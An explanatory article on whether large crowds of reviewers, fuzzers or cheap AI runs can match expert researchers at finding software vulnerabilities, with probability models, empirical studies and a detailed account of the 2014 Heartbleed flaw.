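# Crowds versus elite researchers in software vulnerability discovery

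## The claim that many eyes make bugs shallow

Linus's law is the claim that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that defects become easy to find if enough people work with the software. The programmer Eric Raymond put it forward in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), an essay on how volunteers wrote the operating system Linux, and named it after Linus Torvalds, who led that work. The law soon became an argument about security, where a single defect can let a stranger read private data or take over a machine. The opposing view is that a few very skilled people find most of the flaws that matter, and that no number of ordinary searchers can replace them. A searcher can be a person, a program or one run of an AI model. Now that AI models look for flaws too, the dispute extends to whether many weak models can protect software against an attacker who has one very strong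 model.

### Raymond's argument

Before Linux, Raymond believed that the most important software had to come from a few experts who worked in isolation and released nothing until it was ready. He called this the cathedral style. Linux is open-source software, which means that anybody may read and change its source code. Torvalds instead released new versions constantly, sometimes more than one a day around 1991, and took corrections from anyone. Raymond called this the bazaar style. He tried it himself on an e-mail program, fetchmail, and judged the trial a success.

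The slogan about eyeballs is the short form of the law. The longer form, in the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, says that with enough co-developers and beta-testers (people who try out unfinished versions), "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone". This version allows exceptions, and it concerns people who run and repair software more than people who only read the code. Microsoft's *Linus's Law aka Many Eyes Make All Bugs Shallow* (2006), a company blog post, made that point against people who cited the law as proof that open-source products are safer. It noted that Windows XP Service Pack 2, a closed-source product, had more than a million beta users, and that the freedom to inspect code is no evidence that anyone inspects it. Microsoft was a competitor of Linux, but the post's interpretation of the essay is correct.

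Raymond's early wording of the claim was that every problem would be transparent to somebody. Torvalds objected that the person who first identifies a problem is usually not the one who understands and fixes it, and added that "finding it is the bigger challenge".

Raymond gave two reasons why having more people helps with debugging. He first compared it with the Delphi effect, the observation that the average opinion of many equally expert observers is more reliable than the opinion of one of them picked at random. The comparison is weak, because nobody averages bug reports and one success is enough. His second reason is better. Each new user stresses the program in a different way, and each co-developer brings different habits and tools, so even a complicated bug is more likely to be seen by someone who finds it easy. On this reading, the law is compatible with the importance of talent,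 since a large crowd is partly a means of reaching the one person with the right knowledge, whom nobody could have identified beforehand. Raymond's crowd was also not a random sample of the public, since its members cared enough to use the software, study it and propose a repair that looked reasonable.

In a section added in September 2000, Raymond went further and argued that many people searching in parallel for the cause of a complex bug do much better than a few searching in sequence, even when the few are far more skilled on average. He reasoned that a complex bug can produce several symptoms, each with a different trail back through the code to the cause. Some trails are much longer than others, and a developer can't tell which from the symptoms. Someone working alone is therefore as likely to start with a long trail as a short one, but if many people start at once, one of them will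 probably get a short trail and find the cause quickly. For simple bugs, he conceded, skill and knowledge of the code matter a lot.

Raymond also answered the usual objection to large teams, which comes from the software engineer Fred Brooks. If everybody in a group of N people must talk to everybody else, the group has N(N − 1)/2 lines of communication, or 45 for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred. Raymond replied that most contributors to an open-source project never talk to each other. Typically, a core of one to three developers receives reports from a "halo" of testers and contributors, often hundreds. People in the halo don't have to coordinate with each other, but every report still has to pass through the core.

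Raymond's evidence was Linux. He argued that if the law were false, undiscovered bugs should have brought down a system so complex and changed by so many people, yet it ran for months or years without a restart. That is fair evidence about reliability but little evidence about security, because a computer with a serious security flaw can also run for years without a restart.

### One missing check

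Suppose that a server lets other computers test whether a connection still works. The other computer sends a short text and a number giving the text's length, and the server sends the text back. An honest user's computer sends "hello" and the number 5, but an attacker sends "hello" and the number 5,000. If the programmer forgot to make the server compare the number with the text, the server sends back 5,000 characters from its memory. These are the five of "hello" and the 4,995 stored after them, which may include somebody's password. CIRCL's *CWE-130*, an entry from a public catalogue of recurring software weaknesses, describes this mistake as a length field inconsistent with the data that comes with it. Mondoo's *CWE-130*, another copy of the entry, cites the example of Heartbleed, the flaw that exposed a large part of the web's encrypted traffic until 2014.

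The missing comparison is a programming error, or bug. It is also a vulnerability, or flaw, because someone can use it to break the system's security. Most bugs are of no use to an attacker, but many vulnerabilities begin as ordinary programming defects, according to *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 programs that scan code for security mistakes. *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* cites an assumed rate of one bug for every 35 lines of code. At that rate, a program of a million lines would contain more than 28,000 bugs, only some of them vulnerabilities.

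The flaw is a zero-day as long as the software's maker does not know about it. An exploit is a program that uses the flaw to attack, in this case by sending the oversized requests and picking passwords out of the replies. The patch that fixes the flaw is a line or two of code that compares the two lengths and rejects the message if they differ. It protects only servers whose owners install it. Once the flaw becomes public, it normally receives a CVE, an identifier that, according to the CVE Program's *Terminology*, refers to one specific vulnerability, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one.

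A programmer might catch the mistake in code review, which means reading source code to find errors. But if another part of the program, which the reviewer never opened, already rejects every message with a wrong length, the reviewer's report is a false positive, meaning that it describes a flaw that is not real. Someone has to separate the real and serious flaws from the rest, and this work, called triage, can be thankless. In Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow*, Jeff Atwood, a founder of the programmers' site Stack Overflow, complained of "serious" reports from people who did not know what an exploit was and argued at length that they had found one.

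These distinctions matter when comparing reported results. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) credits one AI system with 39 zero-days in Microsoft Windows, 23 CVEs and $203,000 in rewards. All three figures describe the same work, and the 39 zero-days are not comparable to another team's CVE count.

Triage also bears on Torvalds's remark that finding bugs is the harder part. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that language models have made the search so cheap that the bottleneck is now judging, ranking and repairing what it turns up. Torvalds seems to have run into this problem himself. In May 2026, according to the blog post *AI Bug Reports*, he called the Linux kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because of the flood of AI-generated reports. In Raymond's arrangement, such reports go to the small core of developers.

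### Why users do not stumble on security flaws

Every honest computer in the example sends a matching length, so millions of people could use the server for years without seeing anything wrong. But a bug in a word processor's print function produces a blank page, and the user complains. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier drew this contrast in *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks* (1997), published the same year as Raymond's essay. He observed that a successful printout shows that the print function works, but a safe that opens to the right combination may still be easy to crack. He concluded that no amount of general beta testing would reveal a security flaw.

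This weakens Raymond's argument, in which every trail to a bug begins with a symptom. The missing length check produces no symptom until somebody deliberately sends a false length, so the crowd of users has no trail to follow, however large it grows. That leaves the much smaller crowd of people who go looking for bugs.

Schneier's "no amount" is too strong, because some flaws make programs crash in ordinary use, and a crash report can lead a developer to the cause. According to Coding Horror, users do find important security bugs, but the worst ones are found by people who know the code from the inside. The timing of discoveries also suggests that deliberate study matters more than use. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010) found that the "honeymoon" between a product's release and the discovery of its first vulnerability depended mainly on how familiar the system was, and less on the quality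 of the software.

### Four crowds and their elites

"Crowd" and "elite" have meant different things at different times, and evidence about one pair does not carry over automatically to the next.

When people quote Linus's law, they usually mean the crowd of people who read open-source code. The elite counterpart is the security auditor, who knows how flaws arise and reads code to find them. Most readers look at the part of the program they want to change, according to Datamation's *The Myth of Open Source Security*, and few know much about security beyond a handful of dangerous functions. Open Source Security's *given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow* (2026) goes further and argues that practically nobody was reading the code at all. Language models now find vulnerabilities wherever people point them, it reasons, which could hardly happen if a crowd had already looked there. This is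 a blogger's inference from conversations with practitioners, and a crowd that read without security knowledge would have left much the same flaws behind.

A bug bounty programme invites anyone outside the organisation to look for flaws and pays for each valid one they report. The elite here are the few bounty hunters in this crowd with the most valid reports or the largest rewards. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 programmes on the platform HackerOne and concluded that a hunter can expect to find only a limited number of bugs in any one programme. They took this as support for a theory close to Raymond's, that people have different skills and so find bugs that others miss.

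In fuzzing, the crowd consists of machines. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and records which ones make it fail. In the example, it would eventually send a length that does not fit. The elite is the human researcher who reads the code and works out which input would break it. Fuzzing also relies on skilled people, however, and the results of many machines may depend on the one person who set them up. Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) note in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* that existing discovery methods still depend on human experts for knowledge of the software under test and for intervention along the way.

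The newest crowd consists of cheap AI runs, in which a small model that costs much less than the best of its time goes over the same code repeatedly. It runs inside a scaffold, the surrounding program that chooses what the model sees and filters its reports. The elite is a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence. In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to one, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reviews the sceptics' replies, including a demonstration by the security company AISLE that cheaper models could identify the same bugs. AI runs differ from fuzzing in more than speed. Schneier on Security's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting Zero-Days* (2026) contrasts fuzzers, which throw masses of random input at a program, with Claude Opus 4.6, which studies past fixes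 and looks for similar mistakes that nobody fixed.

An elite can also be a team. According to *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), successful attacks are often the work of several specialists, each of whom knows one area, such as browsers or operating-system kernels. The article also predicts that AI systems will cover many of these areas at once. If that is right, a single frontier model competes with a whole team, and the crowd has to match that team.

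Raymond's best argument for large crowds depended on their members being different from one another, which is truer of some of the four crowds than others. Two bounty hunters have different educations and interests, but two runs of one small model have the same training and may well overlook the same bugs.

### Three ways to match an expert

Saying that a crowd matches an expert can mean that the crowd finds as many flaws, that it finds the same flaws, or that it finds the flaw an attacker will use before the attack.

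A crowd can easily do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, a program might have ten flaws, A to J, of which an expert attacker can find only the last four. A crowd that reports A to F finds more flaws than the attacker, but none of the same ones. A crowd that reports G, H and I finds three of the attacker's four flaws but leaves J open. If the attacker was going to use J, a crowd that reports only J, early enough, does better than either of the others, even though it finds just one flaw and a quarter of the attacker's set.

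Count is the easiest of the three to measure, and the one that bounty programmes and software companies tend to publish. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the browsers Chromium and Firefox, explains why it can be misleading. Known flaws do harm only if attackers independently rediscover them before the maker has issued a patch and users have installed it. A report therefore adds to the count but prevents no harm if attackers would never have found the flaw, or if the maker's own staff would have caught it in time.

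Matching by timing comes closest to what defenders want, and how hard it is depends on the attacker. Schneier wrote in 1997 that defenders must protect against every possible vulnerability, while an attacker has to find only one. An attacker who holds vulnerabilities G, H, I and J and loses J to a patch can turn to G. The crowd then needs to find all four, so matching by timing requires complete overlap by a deadline. An attack that chains several flaws is more fragile, because fixing any one of them can break it, at least until the attacker finds a substitute.

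## Early objections and the arithmetic of many reviewers

In the years after Raymond's essay, critics of Linus's law had two main complaints. One was Schneier's, that an attacker needs only one flaw while the defender must deal with all of them. The other was that publishing source code does not ensure that anyone qualified reads it. Hoepman and Jacobs (2008), in *Increased security through open source*, set out both objections, then defended open source against them. In their summary of the critics' case, many projects go quiet after a busy start, while attackers are sure to study the code. Open projects also seldom select contributors by skill, and some contributors are hostile. In November 2003 Linux developers discovered a back door, a deliberately hidden way into the system, in what looked like a harmless error check.

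They replied that different users are likely to find different bugs, so a project that collects everybody's patches removes many bugs. They also cited evidence that open-source projects released patches almost twice as fast as makers of closed software. Fast patching doesn't help with a flaw that nobody has found, so their argument depends mostly on the claim about different users. The strength of that claim depends on how likely each searcher is to find each flaw and how much the searchers differ.

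### How many searchers it takes

Let p be the detection probability, the chance that one searcher, looking once, finds a given flaw. The searcher misses it with probability 1 − p. If n searchers look independently, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose each searcher independently has probability p of finding a given bug. With p = 0.1, two searchers have a 19% chance of finding it between them, ten have 65%, and 22 have 90%. Reaching 90% takes 230 searchers with p = 0.01 and about 2,300 with p = 0.001. With p = 0, no number is enough. For small p, the crowd needed for a 90% chance is roughly 2.3/p. Doubling that crowd raises the chance to 99%, because the added searchers have a 90% chance of finding the bug if the first group misses it.

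By the same arithmetic, matching an expert who finds a given flaw nine times out of ten takes 22 people who each find it one time in ten, or 230 people who each find it one time in a hundred. No crowd can replace the expert if its members would never recognise the flaw.

On this model, Linus's law holds for every flaw with p above zero, since some number of searchers would almost certainly find it. But that number may be too large to be practical. A flaw with a p of one in a million would take 2.3 million searchers, and no project has that many people reading its code.

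Some early evidence suggested that open-source code had too few reviewers, or that they missed too much. *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* cites Ozment and Schechter's finding that the "foundational" vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, an open-source operating system, had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years, and remarks that this seems to refute Raymond. If the chance of discovery was the same every year, a median of 2.6 years means that reviewers together had about a 23% chance per year of finding any one of these flaws. That is low for code that anyone could read, but it could mean either that few people looked or that many looked and missed the flaws. Only the second would count against Raymond's claim.

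### Why average skill does not settle the matter

Some flaws in a program are harder to find than others. If p is the chance that one searcher finds a given flaw and n is the number of searchers, the crowd's coverage, meaning the share of flaws its members find between them, is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^n over all the flaws. A crowd's coverage can therefore differ greatly between two programs even if a single searcher would find the same share of flaws in each.

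| Flaws in the program | One searcher finds, on average | 22 searchers find between them |
|---|---|---|
| Every flaw has p = 0.1 | 10% | 90% |
| Half have p = 0.19, half have p = 0.01 | 10% | 59% |
| One in ten has p = 1, the rest have p = 0 | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, the first searcher finds every flaw that anyone will ever find, and the other 21 find the same ones again. The middle row is less extreme, but most of the effort still goes into rediscovering the easier half of the flaws. The crowd finds 99% of the easier flaws and only 20% of the harder ones. Compared with the first row, that is about nine percentage points more on the easier half and about 70 fewer on the harder half. For any crowd of two or more, if the average p stays the same, coverage is lower when p varies between flaws, because the crowd loses more on the harder flaws than it gains on the easier ones.

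A test of individual reviewers therefore cannot show how good a crowd of them would be. Comparing two reviewers' lists is more informative, so the measured overlap between reviewers matters a great deal to the dispute. If a program has 100 flaws, two reviewers in the first row find about ten each and have about one in common, while two in the last row find the same ten.

### Shared blind spots

The formula also assumes that the searchers are independent, meaning that one person's chance of failing does not depend on whether another has failed. People who learned from the same teachers or use the same tools are not independent.

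Suppose that only one programming course in 50 teaches the technique needed to recognise a certain flaw, and that a programmer who knows the technique finds the flaw half the time. A programmer picked at random then has p = 0.01. If a project picks 230 programmers at random from all the courses, its chance of finding the flaw is 90%. If all 230 took the same course, the chance is only 2%, even though the size of the crowd and the average skill are the same. This is because somebody is practically certain to find the flaw if that course taught the technique, and nobody will if it did not.

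Recruiting more graduates of the same course would not help at all, but recruiting from other courses would. To reach 90%, the project would have to recruit from 114 courses, even with an unlimited supply of graduates from each. Repeated runs of a single AI model may be more like the 230 graduates of one course than the mixed crowd.

Reviewers can sometimes overcome a blind spot. In a later code review experiment, many of the developers who had missed a vulnerability caused by poor input checking could identify it once the researchers told them it was there. They had the knowledge but were not looking for the problem, so a checklist might have been enough. Another 60 participants could not find the flaw even after the warning. Adding more people like them would have helped little, at least without training.

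Some evidence also suggests that whole projects have fewer blind spots than individuals. In 135,560 review comments from the programming language PHP and the encryption library OpenSSL, reviewers raised security concerns in 35 of 40 categories of coding weakness. But recognising a kind of mistake once is much easier than catching every instance of it.

### Anderson's attacker with a day job

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, added an attacker to these calculations in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He imagined that Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer. Brian works for the British Army and has to learn of the bugs before Paddy does. Paddy has a day job and can spend only 1,000 hours a year on testing. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, which together give him the equivalent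 of 10,000,000 hours of testing a year.

The software has 1,000,000 bugs, each with a mean time between failures of 1,000,000,000 hours, so a tester would need a billion hours, on average, to find any particular one. For testing measured in hours, the earlier formula becomes 1 − e^(−h/M), where h is the number of hours spent and M is the bug's mean time between failures. When h is small compared with M, this is very nearly h/M.

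Paddy has a one-in-a-million chance of finding any particular bug in a year, and there are a million bugs, so Paddy can expect to find one. Brian, with 10,000 times as many hours, can expect to find about 10,000. But Brian's chance of finding Paddy's bug is only 10,000,000 divided by 1,000,000,000, or 1%.

Anderson's printed results, 100,000 bugs for Brian and a 10% chance, do not follow from the stated inputs. They would require Brian to have 100 million hours a year. The corrected figures make the argument stronger. Anderson also wrote that Brian would find Paddy's bug after ten years, but Brian's chance of having found it by then is still under 10%, and he would need about 230 years to reach 90%. After ten years Paddy would have about ten bugs, and Brian would have to know all of them.

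Brian can find thousands of bugs and still miss the one that matters, because Paddy can use any of the million while Brian has to find one particular bug. The size of the pool therefore makes only Paddy's task easier. If the program had only 1,000 bugs, each as hard to find as before, Paddy would need 1,000 years on average to find one, but Brian's chance of finding a particular bug in a year would still be 1%.

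Paddy is also not an expert and is no better at testing, hour for hour, than Brian's staff, but still wins against a crowd with 10,000 times the resources. The example is often useful against the idea that only a brilliant attacker can beat a large defence, because here an ordinary attacker wins by luck.

Anderson considered several ways Brian might overcome this disadvantage. One possibility is that only 1% of the bugs matter for security. Paddy then needs about 100 people to find one a year, but their effort is still a hundredth of Brian's, and Brian's chance of already having found their bug is still 1%. Another is that a single repair can remove many flaws at once. If half of the security-critical bugs are memory errors of one type, a new compiler (the program that translates source code into a form the computer can run) might eliminate them all. But this slows Paddy's group only in proportion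 to the bugs removed. With half of them gone, the group needs two years to find a bug instead of one.

The most promising solution is to make the security-critical part of the system small enough for testers to find every bug in it, which leaves fewer bugs for Paddy to find. Anderson thought this design was unlikely to be adopted soon, because it makes applications harder to write and software companies compete for application developers.

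All of these answers accept the assumption that every bug is equally obscure, and the result depends heavily on it. Suppose instead that the program has 1,000 flaws, each with a mean time between failures of 1,000,000 hours. If Brian did nothing, Paddy would again find about one a year. But Brian's 10,000,000 hours of testing now give him a better than 99.99% chance of finding any given flaw within the year, and he takes about five weeks on average. The huge defending crowd, almost useless in the first program, now nearly always finds a flaw before the attacker does.

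Even Brian's finds may be wasted. Anderson remarked that Brian would by then be sending so many reports that Microsoft would have set its e-mail to discard them. The formula for many searchers counts a flaw as dealt with once somebody finds it, so it leaves out triage and repair.

### Whether open code helps the attacker or the defender

A year later, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Anderson argued that, under ideal conditions, publishing source code helps attackers and defenders equally.

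Testers first remove the bugs that are easiest to trigger. After t hours of testing and repair, a program fails at a rate of roughly K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code. If K is 1, a program that has had 10,000 hours of testing fails about once every 10,000 hours.

Now suppose that the maker hides the source code, and that this makes every bug ten times harder to find, both for attackers and for the maker's own testers. The testers' 10,000 hours then achieve only what 1,000 hours would have achieved with the source, so they leave more bugs behind. An attacker with the source could find one of these in about 1,000 hours, but an attacker without it needs ten times as long. That is 10,000 hours again, so the two effects cancel.

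Companies let some of their own staff test with the source code before release. Anderson argued that this makes little difference in the long run, because tens of thousands of outside beta testers soon put in far more effort than the staff did, even if each outsider is 100 times less efficient.

The cancellation relies on the mixture of easy and hard bugs, and it fails in the Paddy and Brian example. Brian removes only 1% of the bugs in a year, so his testing hardly affects Paddy. If secrecy made every bug ten times harder to find, Brian would find about 1,000 of the million bugs in a year instead of 10,000, but Paddy would need ten years instead of one to find a single bug, so secrecy would clearly favour the defence. Anderson's two papers are therefore about different kinds of program, although the second cites the first. The second paper does name a large number of obscure bugs as a condition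 that favours attackers, and it notes that even a million hours of testing would give a defender very little chance of finding the bug an enemy will use. With the earlier inputs, that chance is 0.1%, which agrees with the corrected arithmetic.

The symmetry can also fail for practical reasons. When a researcher publishes a new type of attack, searching the Linux source code for places where it works may be much easier than building the tests that would reveal the same weakness in Windows. Attackers of the open system then have a temporary lead.

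The people who receive reports may not act on them either. Anderson and colleagues once gave a company nine months to repair a flaw before they published it, and the company spent those months arguing about which department was to blame. Governments also have reasons to keep the flaws they find secret, and a secret flaw does not help the rest of the crowd defend itself. Anderson wrote in 2001 that an American intelligence agency could protect 250 million Americans by reporting a Windows flaw to Microsoft, or keep quiet and spy on 500 million Europeans and Japanese.

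Another assumption is that people test at random. Volunteers generally work on the failures that annoy them, and Anderson doubted that they would give the Linux software for smartcard readers as much attention as a hostile government might. This is a more precise version of the early complaint about unread code, since a component is protected only by the scrutiny it actually gets. Anderson also gave a counter-argument from the legal scholar Yochai Benkler, that a very large community will include somebody willing to do almost any job for little reward.

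Differences between testers favour the crowd, and they support Raymond's argument better than the number of reviewers alone. Anderson called it well known that a program can seem very reliable after one person has tested it at length, and that a second tester can then quickly find several bugs. The first tester had already found the bugs he or she was likely to find, so a new tester would find more than the first would by continuing.

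Finally, people in a crowd may leave the work to each other. The economist Hal Varian distinguished between security that depends on everyone's combined effort, on the best defender's effort, or on the worst defender's. Anderson reported that when security depends on combined effort, people always do less than would be best for the group, though reliability still improves as more of them join. Finding a flaw is closer to the best-defender case, since one success is enough, while installing the patch is often closer to the worst-defender case.

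### Thirty hired reviewers

None of these models contains a measured value of p, but an experiment published in 2013 came closer to supplying some. Researchers hired 30 developers to review the code of a small web application by hand. The researchers knew of seven vulnerabilities in it, of three common types. Cross-site scripting lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser, cross-site request forgery makes a visitor's browser send a request the visitor did not intend, and SQL injection sends commands to the site's database through an ordinary input field.

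None of the 30 developers found all seven vulnerabilities, but they could still have been very effective as a group. Suppose each reviewer had an even chance of finding each flaw, independently of the others. One reviewer would find all seven only once in 128 attempts, so it would be no surprise if none of the 30 did. Yet five such reviewers would have an 80% chance of finding all seven between them, and ten would have a 99% chance. If no reviewer could detect one of the seven, however, no group would ever find them all. The best individual's performance is not enough to tell which of these is the case.

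More experience did not necessarily make a reviewer more accurate or effective. An employer could not have relied on length of experience to pick the best reviewer, so hiring several would have been a sensible precaution. This fits Raymond's view of the crowd as a way to reach a person whom nobody could have identified beforehand. It is weaker evidence against elites, because a long career is not the same as exceptional skill at finding flaws, and a small application with familiar types of vulnerability gives such skill little opportunity to make a difference.

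The number of false vulnerabilities a developer reported was significantly correlated with the number of real ones, so productive reviewers also tended to create more work for whoever had to check the reports. In a group, this extra work can become a serious burden. If ten reviewers each report three real flaws and three false ones, many of the real reports will be duplicates, and the combined list can contain no more than seven real flaws but as many as 30 false ones.

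### Files with many authors

Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams looked for the effects of Linus's law in working software by comparing logs of who changed each file with the vulnerabilities reported after release. Their first study, from 2009, covered the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. According to the abstract in *Publications*, RIT's list of Meneely's papers, files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times more likely to have a vulnerability than other files. In 2010 they added PHP and Wireshark, a program for analysing network traffic. In all three projects, files that six or more developers had changed were at least four times more likely to have one.

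These ratios are large, but they apply to a small share of the vulnerable files. Meneely's doctoral dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* (2011), gives the underlying figures. In Linux, 44.4% of the files with nine or more developers were vulnerable, against 2.9% of the others, but the first group made up only 9.5% of all vulnerable files.

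The study counted people who changed a file, and its log does not show anyone who only read the file and found nothing to change. This limits what the results can show about Raymond's claim, which they seem to contradict, and about Meneely's suggestion that too many eyeballs might be bad for security. Each change is also another chance for somebody to introduce a flaw, so the formula for many searchers can be used to calculate the chance that a flaw is introduced rather than found. If every change had a 1% chance of introducing a vulnerability, a file with four changes would have a 4% chance of containing one and a file with 14 changes would have a 13% chance, even if a single person made all of them.

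Those change counts are close to the real averages for Linux. The dissertation gives the following averages per file, where "other" means files without a known vulnerability.

| Project | Developers: vulnerable files | Developers: other files | Changes: vulnerable files | Changes: other files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 5.0 | 2.2 | 14.2 | 4.0 |
| PHP | 6 | 1 | 18 | 2 |
| Wireshark | 6 | 3 | 13 | 4 |

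In every project, the vulnerable files differ from the others more in the number of changes than in the number of developers. Files that change often have many authors and many opportunities for error. Files with more developers could therefore be vulnerable more often even if additional readers made every file safer.

A second difficulty is that the researchers could count only known vulnerabilities. People may find more of the flaws in a file that many of them work on. If so, Linus's law would make the most closely watched files look the most vulnerable. Meneely called files with no known vulnerabilities "neutral" rather than safe.

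Some later results suggest that who makes the changes matters, as well as how many there are. In 2013 Meneely and colleagues traced 68 vulnerabilities in Apache, a widely used web server, to the 124 changes that had introduced them. According to RIT's list, a change was twice as likely to introduce a vulnerability if its author was new to that code. A file with many authors has probably had many newcomers.

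The 2009 study also found that files worked on by otherwise separate groups of developers were more likely to be vulnerable. The researchers counted this in Raymond's favour, reasoning that the groups were not sharing their different perspectives and so missed the benefit expected under Linus's law. That reading is generous to Raymond, who thought it a strength of open source that most contributors never talk to each other. The result fits Brooks's warning about poor coordination at least as well.

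A fairer test would count reviewers, as Meneely and colleagues did in 2014 for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. They analysed 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities found after release. Files with more reviewers were again more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers controlled for file size. But files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews that fixed vulnerabilities.

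The Chromium result is harder to reconcile with Linus's law than the earlier ones, because the reviewers were reading code to catch mistakes. But it doesn't show that additional reviewers do harm, since a project may assign more of them to code that looks risky. General experience was a poor guide to success in the 2013 experiment, but Chromium files tended to be safer when their reviewers had experience fixing vulnerabilities. This suggests that a few reviewers with the right background may be more useful than many without it.

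In *Characterizing and Understanding Software Developer Networks in Security Development*, Wang and Nagappan (2019) found that security work was not concentrated among a few "hero" developers in eight of nine open-source projects, though they counted the people who introduced and fixed vulnerabilities, not those who found them.

The logs can also help reviewers decide which files to read first. Meneely used a statistical model based on them to select 5.3% of the Linux files, which contained 31.6% of the known vulnerable ones. A reviewer who started with those files would open a vulnerable one about six times as often as a reviewer who chose at random. For a defender with few experts, this helps more than adding a modest number of reviewers. But the logs of an open-source project are public, so an attacker can make the same selection.

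Meneely also took part in a 2015 study of Chromium that bears on Raymond's evidence, the reliability of Linux. The researchers compared 374,686 ordinary bugs with 703 vulnerabilities and found only a weak association between them. According to RIT's list, the files with the most bugs for their size were not the ones with the most vulnerabilities. A crowd that is good at making software reliable may therefore be working in the wrong files to find vulnerabilities.

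### Popular packages and unread ones

If more users mean more people looking for flaws, popular software should have more reported flaws and fewer left to find. Ruohonen and Ramadan (2025), in *The Popularity Hypothesis in Software Security*, examined 381,993 PHP packages, nearly all of the main public collection. They measured popularity in several ways, including how many times a package had been installed, how many other packages relied on it and how many developers had marked it as interesting. Only 777 packages (0.2%) had ever had a reported vulnerability, and these were more popular on average than the rest.

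The paper replicated an earlier study of Java packages, which had concluded that popularity was not a reliable indicator of security. The two results conflict, and the newer one is based on a much larger sample. But the relationship it found is weak. In a regression, the popularity measures and the number of releases together explained less than 5% of the variation in reported vulnerabilities.

The number of releases also distinguished the 777 packages. Ruohonen and Ramadan trained programs to tell packages with reported vulnerabilities from those without, and scored them on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best program using only the number of releases scored 0.79. Adding all the measures of popularity raised the best score to 0.84. A long release history means many changes to the code, so some of the apparent effect of popularity may come from frequent code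 changes, which also complicate the Linux results.

At least two explanations are possible for what remains. Attackers and researchers may prefer to search popular packages, where a flaw is worth more, or popular packages may have more developers who review the code and report what they find. Either would raise the number of reports even if popular code were no worse than unpopular code. Ruohonen and Ramadan doubted that the 381,216 packages without a reported vulnerability were free of security problems, and suggested that Linus's law probably has something to do with which flaws people report. On that view, the law describes the popular packages reasonably well, but nobody may ever have looked for flaws in most of the others.

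## Heartbleed and other flaws that stayed hidden for years

Even very popular software can have code that goes largely unread. In April 2014 the public learned that OpenSSL, the open-source software that many web servers use to encrypt their connections, had contained a simple and very serious flaw for more than two years. Critics of Linus's law have cited this flaw, Heartbleed, ever since.

### The unchecked heartbeat

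Heartbleed was the missing length check in the "hello" example. It was in OpenSSL's heartbeat feature, which lets a computer test whether an encrypted connection still works. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) describes a heartbeat request as one byte for the message type, two bytes for the stated length of a text, the text itself, and at least 16 bytes of random padding. A request with the text "hello" is therefore at least 24 bytes long. A vulnerable server stores the request in memory and, without checking the stated length, copies that many bytes into its reply, starting with the first letter of the text.

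An attacker could send "hello" and give its length as 65,535, the largest number that fits in the two-byte length field. A vulnerable server then copied the five letters and the 65,530 bytes after them. The first 16 of those bytes were the request's own padding, and the rest were whatever happened to be in the server's memory.

The server didn't need to rely on the stated length, because it had a count of the bytes that had arrived. The patch adds 1, 2 and 16 to the stated length and discards the request if the total is larger than that count. In this example the total is 65,554, but only 24 bytes arrived. The technical standard for heartbeats already required software to discard such requests.

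Besides passwords, the leaked memory could include the cookies that keep users logged in and the private key a site uses to prove its identity. An attacker could not choose which part of memory came back, but could repeat the request. Anyone who obtained the key could impersonate the site and, in many cases, decrypt traffic they had recorded earlier. The web company Cloudflare put a vulnerable server online as a test, and on 12 April at least two researchers extracted its key.

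### One reviewer on New Year's Eve

Robin Seggelmann, a doctoral student in Germany, wrote the heartbeat code and co-wrote the standard. He later said he had missed validating a variable containing a length. Stephen Henson, OpenSSL's only full-time developer, reviewed the code and also missed the mistake. Portside's *How Heartbleed Broke the Internet* reports that Henson received the code at about 11 p.m. on 31 December 2011 and had added it to OpenSSL by midnight. The code reached users on 14 March 2012 in version 1.0.1, which had heartbeats switched on by default. The OpenSSL team disclosed the flaw and released the patch on 7 April 2014.

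Henson's core colleagues were three volunteers, and the project received about $2,000 a year in donations, according to Business Standard's *Heartbleed highlights a contradiction in the web* (2014). An article in the programmers' magazine ACM Queue estimated that this would pay for about 20 hours of a good programmer's time. OpenSSL had more than half a million lines of code, so reading all of it in 20 hours would have meant reading more than 25,000 lines an hour.

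Steve Marquess, who ran the foundation that raised money for OpenSSL, described its finances in an essay that Zeus News reprinted. Besides receiving donations, the team sold support and consulting at $250 an hour, but total revenue never passed $1 million a year. Most customers paid for particular features or for help with government certification. Marquess told Portside that this left no room for code audits and security reviews.

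Marquess also said OpenSSL had never had a security audit. But Business Standard reports that Ben Laurie, one of the volunteers, spent a year auditing it for an American defence research agency around 2004. Even if Laurie's work counts as a security audit, it came about seven years before the heartbeat code existed.

This small team's software was very widely used. Durumeric and colleagues estimated that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable, including at least 44 of the top 100. The range is wide because many sites had installed the patch before the researchers could scan them. Netcraft, a company that surveys the web, found heartbeats enabled on 17.5% of the encrypted sites it checked, or about half a million certificates. The flaw also affected printers, firewalls, security cameras and a cash register system for pizza restaurants.

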